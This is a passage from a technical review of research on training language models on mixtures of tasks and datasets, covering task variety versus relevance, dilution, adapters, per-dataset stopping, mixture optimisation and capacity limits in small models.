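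In a companion experiment, Wei and colleagues separated the number of datasets from the variety of tasks more clearly by keeping all seven kinds of task and varying the number of datasets per kind from one to four. Using more datasets improved accuracy on the unseen kinds by almost 10% on average. Writing ten differently worded instructions for each dataset instead of one had a very small effect, which disappeared when there were four datasets per kind.

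In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. They trained the 3-billion-parameter T5 on up to 757 of their 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition, and tested it on 119 others, all of types excluded from training. ROUGE-L scores rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, as MMLU accuracy did in the Flan experiment.

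The number of examples mattered far less. The score on unseen tasks stopped improving at 64 examples per task, about 2% of the roughly 3,100 in the collection's average task. This helps explain why dilution lowers unseen accuracy so little. A task that contributes to general skill seems to do so mostly within a few dozen examples, so each task's share can shrink with little loss if the freed examples go to new tasks.

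Wang and colleagues also estimated how adding training tasks compares with using a larger model. A 770-million-parameter T5 trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, and the 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4. At least on this test, training on about six times as many tasks made up for using a model about a quarter of the size.

Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, fine-tuned Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT model on sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, each containing the smaller sets, and kept the training at 4,000 steps. They tested the models on tasks from categories absent from training, unseen tasks from categories present in training, and new examples of the trained tasks. Accuracy on both kinds of unseen task rose as the number of training tasks grew. Accuracy on the trained tasks stayed flat, even when the added tasks belonged to the same categories.

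The flat line differs from the peak and decline in the Flan experiment. The two results are still consistent, because the T5 curves declined less as models grew and OPT-30B has almost three times as many parameters as the largest T5. The experiments also differ in task collection, architecture and test tasks, so size may not fully explain the difference.

Another of Iyer and colleagues' experiments suggests why a large model can tolerate dilution. They changed the share of training that came from the 2021 FLAN collection. At 5%, the model scored 85.8 on trained FLAN tasks, and in nine mixtures with shares between 20% and 35% it scored from 83.6 to 86.8. Four to seven times the practice made no consistent difference, so the model had probably learned those tasks about as well as it could at the lowest share. Scores on FLAN tasks from categories absent from training did respond, rising from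 79.2 to between 81.2 and 91.2. (Other sources' shares changed too, so not all of that rise belongs to FLAN.)

Iyer and colleagues did find that mixtures that worked well for FLAN and PromptSource, another large collection, did badly on unseen reasoning tasks. With worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning score was 23.4 under the original shares and 13.1 under the mixture they finally chose. An average over all unseen tasks would hide this tradeoff between different kinds of task.

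Another scaling test increased the number of task categories from 4 to 93, instead of the number of individual tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on unseen tasks improved as categories were added. With worked examples, it tended to fall, and accuracy on trained tasks stayed the same or dropped slightly. The four starting categories were the largest and already held 673 tasks, so much of the benefit may already have been present at the start of the test.

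### When "trade-off" is the right word

There is a strict trade-off between accuracy on familiar and unseen data only if the training budget is fixed, a gain on one comes with a loss on the other, and no better weighting of the mixture would avoid that loss. Much of the evidence fails at least one of these conditions.

When the mixture contains only a few similar datasets, accuracy often rises on both trained and unseen tasks. In *Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering*, Friedman, Dodge and Chen (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base, which has about 128 million parameters, on the six source datasets of the MRQA competition. They compared one model trained on the mixture with six models trained on one dataset each. The mixture model scored higher on all six datasets, with an average F1 of 81.6 against 80.5. The largest gains were 2.4 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on NewsQA, and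 the smallest was 0.2 on SearchQA. The datasets share one question format, and each contributed up to 75,000 examples, so mixing them did not reduce the training data from any one dataset.

The same condition held for UnifiedQA-v2, so its average gains on both trained and unseen tasks don't contradict the decline in the Flan experiment. Lengthening training as datasets are added removes dilution and leaves only competition for model capacity. For the larger T5 models, that competition lowered scores by less than a point on any trained dataset.

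With a fixed budget, the effect of adding tasks depends on how many the mixture already has. Adding a hundred or so tasks to a mixture of 8 improves accuracy on both trained and unseen tasks. Beyond about 200 tasks, the T5 models lost some accuracy on the trained tasks but gained some on MMLU. At OPT-30B's size, accuracy on the trained tasks hardly changed. T5-Small kept losing accuracy on trained tasks after its MMLU score had peaked, so adding more tasks lowered both.

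These thresholds are based on averages, which can hide trade-offs between datasets. The base-size UnifiedQA-v2 improved on both averages but lost 3.4 points on SQuAD 2.0, which would matter to a developer whose users ask SQuAD-style questions. The number 200 is also specific to this collection and to eight particular tasks. A collection whose other tasks had less in common with those eight would probably peak sooner.

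A developer who needs only one task can often avoid choosing between a broad mixture and concentrated training by fine-tuning on the mixture first and then on the target task. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned both plain T5 and T5 already instruction-tuned on the whole collection, each on one target task at a time. The instruction-tuned model reached higher accuracy in fewer steps, both on tasks from the collection and on tasks outside it. The second stage restored the task-specific practice that had been diluted in the mixture. However, this comparison doesn't measure how accurate the resulting specialist is on other tasks.

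### Separate modules for each dataset

A single model that must do well on several source datasets needs another solution, such as MADE (Multi-Adapter Dataset Experts), proposed by Friedman and colleagues. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters inserted between the layers of a network. MADE gives each source dataset its own adapter and its own final component for marking the answer in the passage, while all datasets share the main network. Each adapter adds about 1% more parameters.

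Training has two stages. In the first, every example updates the shared network and the adapter for its own dataset, so the shared network can learn what the datasets have in common. In the second, the shared network stays fixed and each adapter trains further on its own dataset. The adapters can then learn patterns that help on only one dataset, such as a preferred answer length, without applying them to the others.

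No adapter exists for an unseen dataset, so Friedman and colleagues averaged the parameters of the six adapters into one. The table gives average F1.

| Method | Six trained datasets | Six unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on the mixture | 81.6 | 62.1 |
| Separate adapters on a network that was never fine-tuned | 80.8 | 42.7 |
| MADE after the first stage | 81.4 | 62.9 |
| MADE after both stages | 82.2 | 63.5 |

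MADE modestly outperformed the plain mixture, by 0.6 points on trained datasets and 1.4 on unseen ones, and it scored higher on all six unseen targets. The second stage also improved unseen accuracy, although it trained each adapter on a single dataset. Adapters trained without a jointly trained network did poorly on unseen data after averaging, probably because they had become too different from one another to combine.

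On a trained dataset, MADE uses the adapter for that dataset, so it must know which dataset a question comes from. This is harder in a product, where questions arrive unlabelled, than in a benchmark. MADE's advantage over the plain mixture on new datasets also shrinks when examples from them are available. With 256 target examples, the better version of MADE scored 66.6 and the plain mixture 66.2.

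Friedman and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to timing. Their plain mixture model reached its best accuracy on different datasets at different points in training, so no single stopping point suited them all. Drawing more examples from datasets on which the mixture model lagged behind a single-dataset model gave an average of 81.4, slightly below the plain mixture. They suggest this was because the datasets were already balanced in size.

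### Separate stopping times for each dataset

Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *MSFT*, studied this timing problem in newer models. They fine-tuned models on 1,800 examples from each of ten question-answering datasets, including BoolQ, OpenBookQA, ARC's easy questions, GSM8K's school mathematics and MedMCQA's medical exams. They tested each model four times per epoch, or pass through the training data. In Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on the algebra problems of AQuA-RAT and after 2.75 on the science questions of SciQ.

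When training stops at the same point for every dataset, the model has therefore overfitted some and not yet fully learned others. Most developers of open models still train on every dataset in the mixture for the same number of epochs, often two or three.

The best time to stop training on each dataset depends on when the others are dropped, so times found in a trial run may no longer be best when the model is retrained and each dataset is dropped at its time. Koh and colleagues trained on all ten datasets until one began to overfit, then continued with and without it. Removing it shifted the best stopping times of the other nine by 0.91 epochs on average.

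Their method, mSFT, therefore removes datasets one at a time:

1. Train on all the datasets still in the mixture for a set amount of time, saving versions of the model along the way.
2. Find the dataset whose accuracy peaked earliest.
3. Return to the version saved at that peak, remove that dataset, and continue training on the rest.
4. Repeat until no datasets remain.

The table compares mSFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture, by average accuracy across the ten datasets.

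| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | mSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Average | 61.9 | 63.7 |

The two smallest models gained most, 4.4 and 2.7 points, and the others gained between 0.6 and 1.2. Training on the datasets one after another, each to its own best point, averaged 59.7, worse than ordinary mixing, because the model forgot earlier datasets while learning later ones. Under mSFT, accuracy on removed datasets usually fell a little too, but the loss was smaller than the gain from avoiding overfitting.

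There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. The simpler method, which used one trial run and a fixed schedule of removals, averaged 63.4, only 0.3 points below the repeated search. Koh and colleagues also appear to have chosen the stopping points on the same validation questions they used for the reported scores. Every method benefits from this, but mSFT makes more such choices than ordinary fine-tuning, so some of its lead may come from choosing points where scores were high by chance.

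All ten test sets were also used for training, so the results don't measure accuracy on unseen tasks. Dropping a dataset early could improve that accuracy by limiting how much the model learns patterns specific to that dataset. It could also reduce it by narrowing the mixture late in training to the datasets the model learns most slowly.

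## Many tasks or one well-chosen task at the same training budget

In the Flan 2022 experiment, accuracy on an unseen test kept rising as the mixture grew from 8 tasks to about 1,800. Variety may have taught the model a general skill. But a larger collection is also more likely to contain a task that resembles the target, and training on that one task could account for the gain.

If 5% of the tasks in a pool are close to the target, the chance that k tasks drawn at random include at least one of them is

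1 − 0.95ᵏ

This is 34% for 8 tasks and 99% for 100. The table adds a case in which close tasks are much rarer.

| Tasks drawn at random | Chance of a close task if 5% of the pool is close | Chance if 0.1% is close |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 1,600 | over 99.9% | 80% |

If 5% of the training tasks are close to the test task, the benefit of adding tasks should level off at around 100 tasks, but if only 0.1% are close, it should still be growing at 1,600. The steady rise in the Flan experiment therefore doesn't rule out relevance as the explanation, particularly because its unseen test, MMLU, covers 57 subjects that may each have only a few closely related tasks in the collection.

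The average share of close data is 5% whether a mixture has 8 random tasks or 100, but the share is more predictable with 100. With eight equal tasks, it is zero about two times in three and at least 12.5% otherwise. With 100, it is nearly always between 1% and 10%. The relevance explanation therefore holds only if a small amount of close data provides most of the benefit. This is plausible, since scores in the Super-NaturalInstructions study stopped improving at 64 examples per task.

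The two explanations predict different results at a fixed training budget. If only relevance matters, a model trained on just the closest task should do at least as well as one trained on the mixture, and removing the close tasks from the mixture should remove the gain. If variety itself helps, training on a mixture of tasks that are all unlike the target should still beat training on any one of them. In MultiQA's equal-volume comparison, the mixture came just short of the best single source, which fits the relevance explanation better.

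### A test in which no single task is enough

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-If*, came close to isolating the effect of variety. They trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial task, applying a rewriting rule to a string of letters. For example, given the rule "replace ab with cd" and the string "kabel", the model should produce "kcdel". They kept the training set at one million examples and varied the number of distinct rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each.

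Models trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded on new rules, while those trained on fewer than 300 failed, however many examples of each rule they had. The improvement is unlikely to come from more relevant training rules, because knowing how to replace "ab" with "cd" gives the wrong answer for almost any other rule. To succeed on a new rule, a model has to learn to read the rule and apply it.

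With 10,000 or more rules, distributing the training examples very unevenly among them made little difference. With 1,000 rules, a strongly uneven distribution lowered accuracy, probably because many rules then hardly appeared in training. Models trained on up to 500 rules with heavily repetitive patterns, such as "aaabbbccc", never learned to handle less repetitive ones.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B to apply algebraic identities. With 50,000 examples in every run, accuracy on new identities rose with the number of training identities. In both experiments the training and test rules were of the same general type, so the results are evidence that variety within a family of tasks helps, but weaker evidence that training on translation and sentiment analysis would help with reading comprehension.

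### One task against 36 datasets

The best-known challenge to large mixtures is *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Its comparison model was T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter T5 that another team had instruction-tuned on several dozen datasets. Each dataset had several differently worded instructions, and Jang and colleagues counted each wording as a task. The 296 tasks in their own experiments therefore came from 36 datasets, which is much less variety than the usual summary, "300 tasks", implies.

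Each of 296 "experts" was a frozen plain T5 of the same size as T0-3B, with an adapter of about 100 million parameters trained on a single task for five epochs, on up to 50,000 examples. All the experts were tested on 11 datasets that neither they nor T0-3B had trained on. The best expert had trained on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense about everyday situations. It averaged 54.6% accuracy, 3.20 points higher than T0-3B's 51.4%.

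The advantage came entirely from one kind of test:

| Kind of unseen dataset | Number | T0-3B | Cosmos QA expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most plausible continuation | 3 | 62.4 | 76.8 |
| Judging whether one text follows from another | 5 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 2 | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 1 | 51.3 | 49.0 |
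| All | 11 | 51.4 | 54.6 |

On the eight datasets outside the top row, the expert scored about a point lower than T0-3B on average. Choosing a plausible continuation is much like answering a Cosmos QA question, so the result is good evidence that training on one closely matched task can work better than training on a broad mixture. It doesn't show that Cosmos QA teaches a more general skill than the mixture does.

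The way Jang and colleagues chose the expert is a bigger problem. They picked Cosmos QA from 296 experts because it had the highest average on the same 11 datasets used for the comparison, which favours experts that were lucky on those datasets. Only 7 of the 296 beat T0-3B, so a developer choosing at random would have done worse than the mixture about 98% of the time.

This objection applies less to two of their other results. They tested the same Cosmos QA expert on 13 datasets from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tasks, which had not influenced the choice of expert. It averaged 48.1% against T0-3B's 46.8%, but scored lower on seven of the 13. They also tried choosing an expert automatically for each target, by taking 32 target questions without answers, finding the most similar training examples and using the expert that these examples were linked to most often. This scored about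 two points above T0-3B on the 11 datasets, but 5.4 points below it on eight unseen tasks that required writing text.

The best expert also depended heavily on the target task. An expert trained to summarise dialogues had the highest score of any expert on the writing tasks, 6.8 points above T0-3B, but scored 9.2 points below T0-3B on the 11 classification datasets. Choosing the best expert for each of those 11 datasets would give an average of 63.4%, which is 11.9 points above T0-3B. This is an upper limit, because making that choice requires the test answers.

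The comparison didn't hold the training method or budget equal, because T0-3B was an existing model. Adapters alone don't explain the difference, since a T5 fully fine-tuned on all the Cosmos QA instructions still scored 53.5%. Model size may matter more. The 11-billion-parameter T0 averaged 60.8%, and Jang and colleagues suggest larger models may suffer less when tasks interfere with each other.

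### Choosing from 83 tasks with equal training

In *SUPERNOVA*, Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search with a fixed budget. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters. Their candidates were 83 tasks sampled at random from the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks that a language model had judged suitable for training reasoning. Another language model rewrote the questions so that a program could check the answers. They removed questions that Qwen3-0.6B got right in all eight attempts or in none, since these give little or no learning signal.

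Each run used 500 questions and 250 training steps, regardless of the number of tasks. The validation benchmark was a small part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tests that includes word sorting, logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. The main score was pass@8, the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in eight attempts. Pass@8 separated the models better than single attempts did, but varied guessing also raises it. Eight random guesses at a question with two options include the right answer more than 99% of the time.

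Models trained on a single task scored between 13.9% (choosing the correct ending for a short story) and 21.5% (judging whether an opinion supports or undermines a claim). Several tasks made the model worse than it was before training, so adding a random task to a mixture can easily lower the score.

Suvarna and colleagues then mixed the best tasks in two ways. The first mix contained the few tasks with the highest average scores over all 23 tests. The second combined the top few tasks for each test.

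| Number taken from each ranking | One ranking by average score | A separate ranking for each of the 23 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| 16 | 18.3 | 20.2 |

Taking the top 4, 8 or 16 tasks never beat the best of the smaller selections in either column. However, the best result, 22.8%, came from combining the top two tasks for each of 23 tests, which gave 31 different tasks, so these results don't clearly favour training on few tasks. With 500 questions in total, an equal split would give each task about 16.

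The winning mixture was therefore considerably varied, but only because the 23 tests were varied and each task had been chosen for helping with at least one of them. It beat the best single task by only 1.3 points. The scores in the right-hand column also rise and fall without a pattern (choosing the top task for each test gives 16 different tasks and scores 18.3%), which suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise. A run with 31 randomly chosen tasks would have shown how much of the result came from relevance and how much from variety.

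The validation benchmark also gave the mixture an advantage. Suvarna and colleagues chose the training tasks by their effect on BBEH questions, then reported large gains on other questions from the same 23 tests. Using new questions guards against choosing tasks that suit the validation questions by chance, but the tests had already guided the choice of tasks, so they were no longer unfamiliar enough to measure OOD accuracy.

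They also tested on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The table compares Qwen3-0.6B before training, after training on their data, and after the same amount of training on Nemotron-CrossThink, another reasoning dataset that mixes several domains.

| Benchmark | Before training | Nemotron-CrossThink | SUPERNOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 55.3 | 55.7 | 56.2 |
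| BIG-Bench Hard | 52.4 | 69.9 | 81.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) | 34.4 | 49.1 | 49.4 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 71.9 | 70.0 | 71.4 |

The average lead over Nemotron-CrossThink is 3.4 points, but most of it comes from BIG-Bench Hard, which resembles BBEH but is easier. On the other three benchmarks, the average lead is 0.7 points. The score on MMLU-Pro, the closest of the four to ordinary question answering, was only 0.9 points higher than the untrained model's.

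A final set of about 25,000 questions from the same 31 tasks also improved larger Qwen3 models and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Qwen3-4B gained 4.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 21 on ZebraLogic. A developer could therefore use a small model to search for useful tasks before training a larger one.

### Recognising a close task in advance

The relevance explanation is hard to apply because people can't easily tell which tasks are close to the target. Suvarna and colleagues found that a training task's similarity to the validation questions, whether in meaning or in shared words, poorly predicted how much the task would help. The task's difficulty for the untrained model was also a poor predictor. Some of the best matches look strange, such as questions about how long everyday events last, which ranked first for multi-step arithmetic. Some of these matches may be luck, since the researchers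 chose from 83 candidate tasks using few questions per test.

*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* found similarly surprising results in supervised fine-tuning. Training Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic raised its score on GSM8K's mathematics problems by 3.6 points, while training it on computer code raised it by 9.4. The study attributes this partly to answer length. GSM8K problems need several lines of working, and the code dataset's answers are closer to that length than the short arithmetic answers are.

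A task can therefore help because it teaches the right subject, the right kind of reasoning or just the right length of answer. This weakens the case for choosing a small mixture of relevant tasks. If the only reliable way to find a useful task is to train on it and test the result, a developer who doesn't know the target has good reason to include many tasks, even if only a few will matter.

### Optimising the whole mixture

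Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, developed a way to choose a mixture without knowing the target. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B separately on each of 309 instruction-tuning tasks. They then measured the affinity between every two tasks by how well the model trained on one predicted the answers in the other. Their method, TaskMixPGM, chooses the shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1, to maximise

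ρ × Σ sᵢpᵢ − ½ × Σ Sᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

Sᵢⱼ is the affinity between tasks i and j, and sᵢ is the sum of task i's affinities with all the tasks. The first part favours tasks related to much of the pool, and the second penalises giving large shares to similar tasks. The constant ρ sets the balance between them. A task related to many others is more likely to be close to an unknown target, so the first part can be seen as a guess at which tasks will be relevant, and the second as a way to spread training across different tasks in case that guess is wrong.

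The example solution gave a share of the budget to 206 of the 309 tasks. That number depends on two choices by Chanda and colleagues, so it doesn't mean that a model needs 206 tasks. They set ρ in advance so that about two-thirds of the pool would remain, and they added a constant to each task's affinity with itself so that the problem had a single best solution. Reducing this constant as far as possible left 67 tasks, and removing it put the entire budget on one task.

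They tested the 206-task mixture on three models at two budgets and compared it with several other methods. One gave all 309 tasks equal shares. Another, LESS, selected separate training data for each benchmark, choosing examples whose effect on the model's parameters was most similar to that of the benchmark's own examples. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

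| Model | Training examples | Equal shares | LESS | TaskMixPGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 25,000 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 50,000 | 37.8 | 35.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25,000 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50,000 | 27.1 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25,000 | 36.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50,000 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 51.7 |

The optimised mixture beat an equal split of the budget across all tasks in every case. It also beat LESS, even though LESS had examples from each benchmark and trained a separate model for each one. This counts against the strongest form of the relevance explanation, in which data selected for the target should always win. But LESS's similarity measure may be poor, as the measures in SUPERNOVA were. A fairer test of relevance would also compare the mixture with the best single task for each benchmark at the same budget.

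### Kinds of diversity

Holding the budget fixed still leaves the question of which differences between examples count as variety. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, compared three measures on the same data. They started with 117,000 instructions and had one language model write all the answers, to keep the quality even. From these they built training sets of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 examples that ranged from the least to the most diverse they could make by each measure:

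- Topic: the number of subject clusters covered.
- Tag: the number of labels covered, such as a topic, an intention or a sentiment.
- Word: the number of distinct words or word pieces, leaving out very common and very rare ones.

They applied each measure first to the instructions and then to the answers, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each set. A language model then scored the fine-tuned model's replies against those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, with 50 meaning a tie. The table shows roughly how many points the score changed from the least to the most diverse set, based on a straight line fitted to the results.

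| Training examples | Topics in instructions | Tags in instructions | Words in instructions | Topics in answers | Tags in answers | Words in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +2.4 | +4.9 | −5.5 | +0.7 | +3.6 | +5.4 |
| 20,000 | +1.7 | +3.8 | −2.8 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +6.7 |
| 30,000 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.8 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +10.1 |

A greater variety of words helped most in the answers and did harm in the instructions. Li and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the answers. Depending on the measure of diversity, the effect of more diversity ranged from a loss of five points to a gain of ten. These effects are not directly comparable, because the gap between the least and most diverse sets differs from measure to measure. The benchmarks were open-ended chat requests, so it is unclear whether varied wording would help as much when the expected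 answer is a name or a date.

In *Diversity as a Reward*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on two question-answering sets, among others. They pooled 40,000 examples of common sense, reasoning, mathematics and code, then ranked the examples in each domain by their similarity to the other domains. Each training set contained 8,000 examples from one part of this ranking, so all the sets had the same number of examples and domains.

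Which part of the ranking worked best depended on the model. From one end of the ranking to the other, Llama 3.1 8B's average over seven benchmarks rose from 37.2 to 39.0, while Qwen2 7B's fell from 54.1 to 51.1. On Natural Questions, Llama's score rose from 19.3 to 23.8 and Qwen2's fell from 15.2 to 9.3. On TriviaQA, both models changed by less than two points. A choice of data that improves one model's closed-book answers can make another's worse, even with the same number of examples from the same four domains.

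### Narrow and broad training with reinforcement learning

Most recent reinforcement-learning studies of transfer use mathematics, programming, puzzles or simulated environments rather than question answering, so they provide indirect evidence about question-answering mixtures. They do show how narrow training affects other abilities.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Changes outside the training domains ranged from a 28-point loss to a 24-point gain, and six of the 18 models improved there.

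The models also differed in training method and data, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge questions. Training on mathematics also improved performance on code, but training on either mathematics or code lowered accuracy on medical, legal, financial and fact-checking tests. The gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened as training continued, then levelled off.

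Their knowledge-trained model is the most relevant to question answering. Its training questions covered many subjects, but it was less accurate than the original model on the medical, legal, financial and fact-checking tests. It did improve at mathematics. Subject variety was therefore not enough to make reinforcement learning on knowledge questions transfer to other knowledge questions, at least for a model this small.

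In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in agents, which are models that take a series of actions to complete a task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in one of four text-based environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a simulated house and a simulated science laboratory. Before this training, they fine-tuned the model on examples from the shop, the house and the laboratory so that it had some success in every environment.

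Training on one environment raised success there by 20 to 61 percentage points. Success in the other environments fell in all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 8 points. Surface resemblance between environments was again a poor predictor of transfer. The house and the laboratory require similar actions, but the model did worse in the laboratory after training in the house than after training in the shop or on Sokoban.

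In the same set-up, Liu and colleagues also added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions the model read, without changing the tasks. This raised average success in the unpractised environments by 6% to 33% in relative terms, with little change in the practised one. Variety within a single environment can therefore limit some of the damage from narrow training, perhaps because the model relies less on exact wording.

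Earlier fine-tuning on a broader mixture can protect a model's performance in the environments the mixture contains. Later reinforcement learning on Sokoban reduced success in the shop by 56% without this fine-tuning, compared with 11% when the model had first trained on examples from the shop, the house and the laboratory. But the mixture contained no Sokoban, and it made performance on Sokoban more vulnerable to later training. After reinforcement learning in the shop, success on Sokoban fell by 36% in the model that had trained on the mixture and rose by 2% in the one that hadn't. This is what we would expect if the benefit of a mixture depends on its relevance to the environment being tested.

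In R1-Searcher, reinforcement learning on a mixture of two question-answering datasets led to slightly better results on an unseen dataset than training on the better of the two alone. Evidence from programming suggests that adding different problems can help more than adding more of the same kind. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, found that training Qwen3-8B on 81,000 real programming problems instead of 25,000 brought little benefit. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000, with the total amount of training unchanged, gave better results than using the 81,000 real problems on most of the programming tests.

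The gain extended to mathematics, which the training didn't include, for Llama 3.1 8B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but not clearly for Qwen3-8B. Synthetic problems based on random pieces of code also improved programming scores more than those based on solutions to the real problems. Sancaktar and colleagues attribute this to greater diversity. However, their method also produced easier and harder versions of the same problem, so the advantage over real problems may come partly from a better range of difficulty.

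## Why small models fit a mixed training set less well

In several of the experiments above, small models gained less from a large mixture than big ones did. T5-Small, for example, gained the least from UnifiedQA's larger mixture when tested on unseen data, and it was the only model size whose MMLU score peaked before training included the full Flan collection.

The usual explanation is capacity, meaning how much a model can fit at once, which depends mostly on its number of parameters. But a small model can also fit a mixture badly because it trained for too few steps, or because training reached a poor solution when the model could have fit the data better. More steps can help a model that has trained too little, but not one that has reached its capacity.

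### One parameter and two tasks

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and must do two tasks. Its loss on task A is (w − 1)² and its loss on task B is (w − 3)². Training on either task alone brings that task's loss to zero, at w = 1 or w = 3. Training on an equal mixture brings w to 2, where the loss on each task is 1. No other value gives a lower average loss, so further training cannot help. A model with two parameters could set one to 1 for task A and the other to 3 for task B, and have no loss on either.

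Changing the mixture lowers the loss on one task only by raising it on the other. If task A has a share p of the mixture, the best value of w is 3 − 2p.

| Share of task A | Best w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

The loss from mixing tasks also depends on how different the tasks are. If task B's best value were 1.2 instead of 3, an equal mixture would settle at 1.1 and the loss on each task would be only 0.01. Ten datasets that all do best at w = 1 could be mixed without raising the loss on any of them. In this toy case, adding datasets uses up capacity only when they need different values of w.

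### Conflicting gradients

A gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, and each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. At w = 2, the gradient is 2 for task A and −2 for task B, so a step on A lowers w and a step on B raises it. A step on task A with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 1.8, which lowers A's loss from 1 to 0.64 and raises B's from 1 to 1.44. At w = 0, the gradients are −2 and −6, and a step on either task lowers both losses. Training on one task can therefore lower the other's loss early in training and raise it later.

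With many parameters, the test for conflict is the inner product. This multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A small step of size η on task i changes the loss on task j by about

−η × (gradient of i · gradient of j)

If the inner product is negative, the step on task i raises task j's loss. If it is zero, as when each task uses its own parameters, the step has almost no effect on task j's loss.

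*PiKE* (2025), a method for adjusting a mixture during training, applies the same test to each task's gradient and the gradient of the whole mixture. It reports that conflicts are common in small language models but rare in large ones, where the gradients of different tasks usually point in similar directions or are close to perpendicular. The remaining conflicts may also be concentrated in a few layers, as *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) found in models fine-tuned on several languages.

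A model can fit some tasks in a mixture less well even when the tasks conflict little. *MoEMB* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on a whole mixture of tasks with specialists that were each fine-tuned on one group of tasks, using base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The tasks involved turning images and text into numerical vectors for search, which is quite different from question answering. Conflict between nine types of training task averaged 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 and never exceeded 0.035. The general models were still somewhat less accurate than the specialists, and *MoEMB* attributes this mainly to total capacity. The conflict scores describe the gradient at the output vector, so the tasks could still have conflicted over particular parameters.

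### Frequent tasks take up the room

A second toy model explains how a task can go unlearned without any conflict. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a network that can hold only a limited number of features, meaning patterns that it has learned to pick out of its input. Each task needs its own features, and some features reduce its loss more than others. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest value of

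share of the task in the mixture × loss that the feature removes

In a made-up example, 75% of the training questions are trivia and 25% are about contracts. Each task has three features, which reduce the loss on that task by 4, 2 and 1 points. Averaged over the whole training set, the trivia features reduce the loss by 3, 1.5 and 0.75 points, and the contract features by 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Features the network can hold | Remaining loss on trivia | Remaining loss on contracts |
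|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

When trained on both tasks, a network with room for two features learns nothing about contracts, although training on contracts alone would cut the contract loss from 7 to 1. The equations imply that, at the best joint solution, a small change to the network's features reduces neither task's loss. Both gradients are zero, so a test for conflicting gradients would not detect the problem.

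Huang and colleagues trained such networks on 32 regression tasks of unequal frequency, and the wider networks did better mainly on the rare tasks. Training for ten times as long did not lower the loss further.

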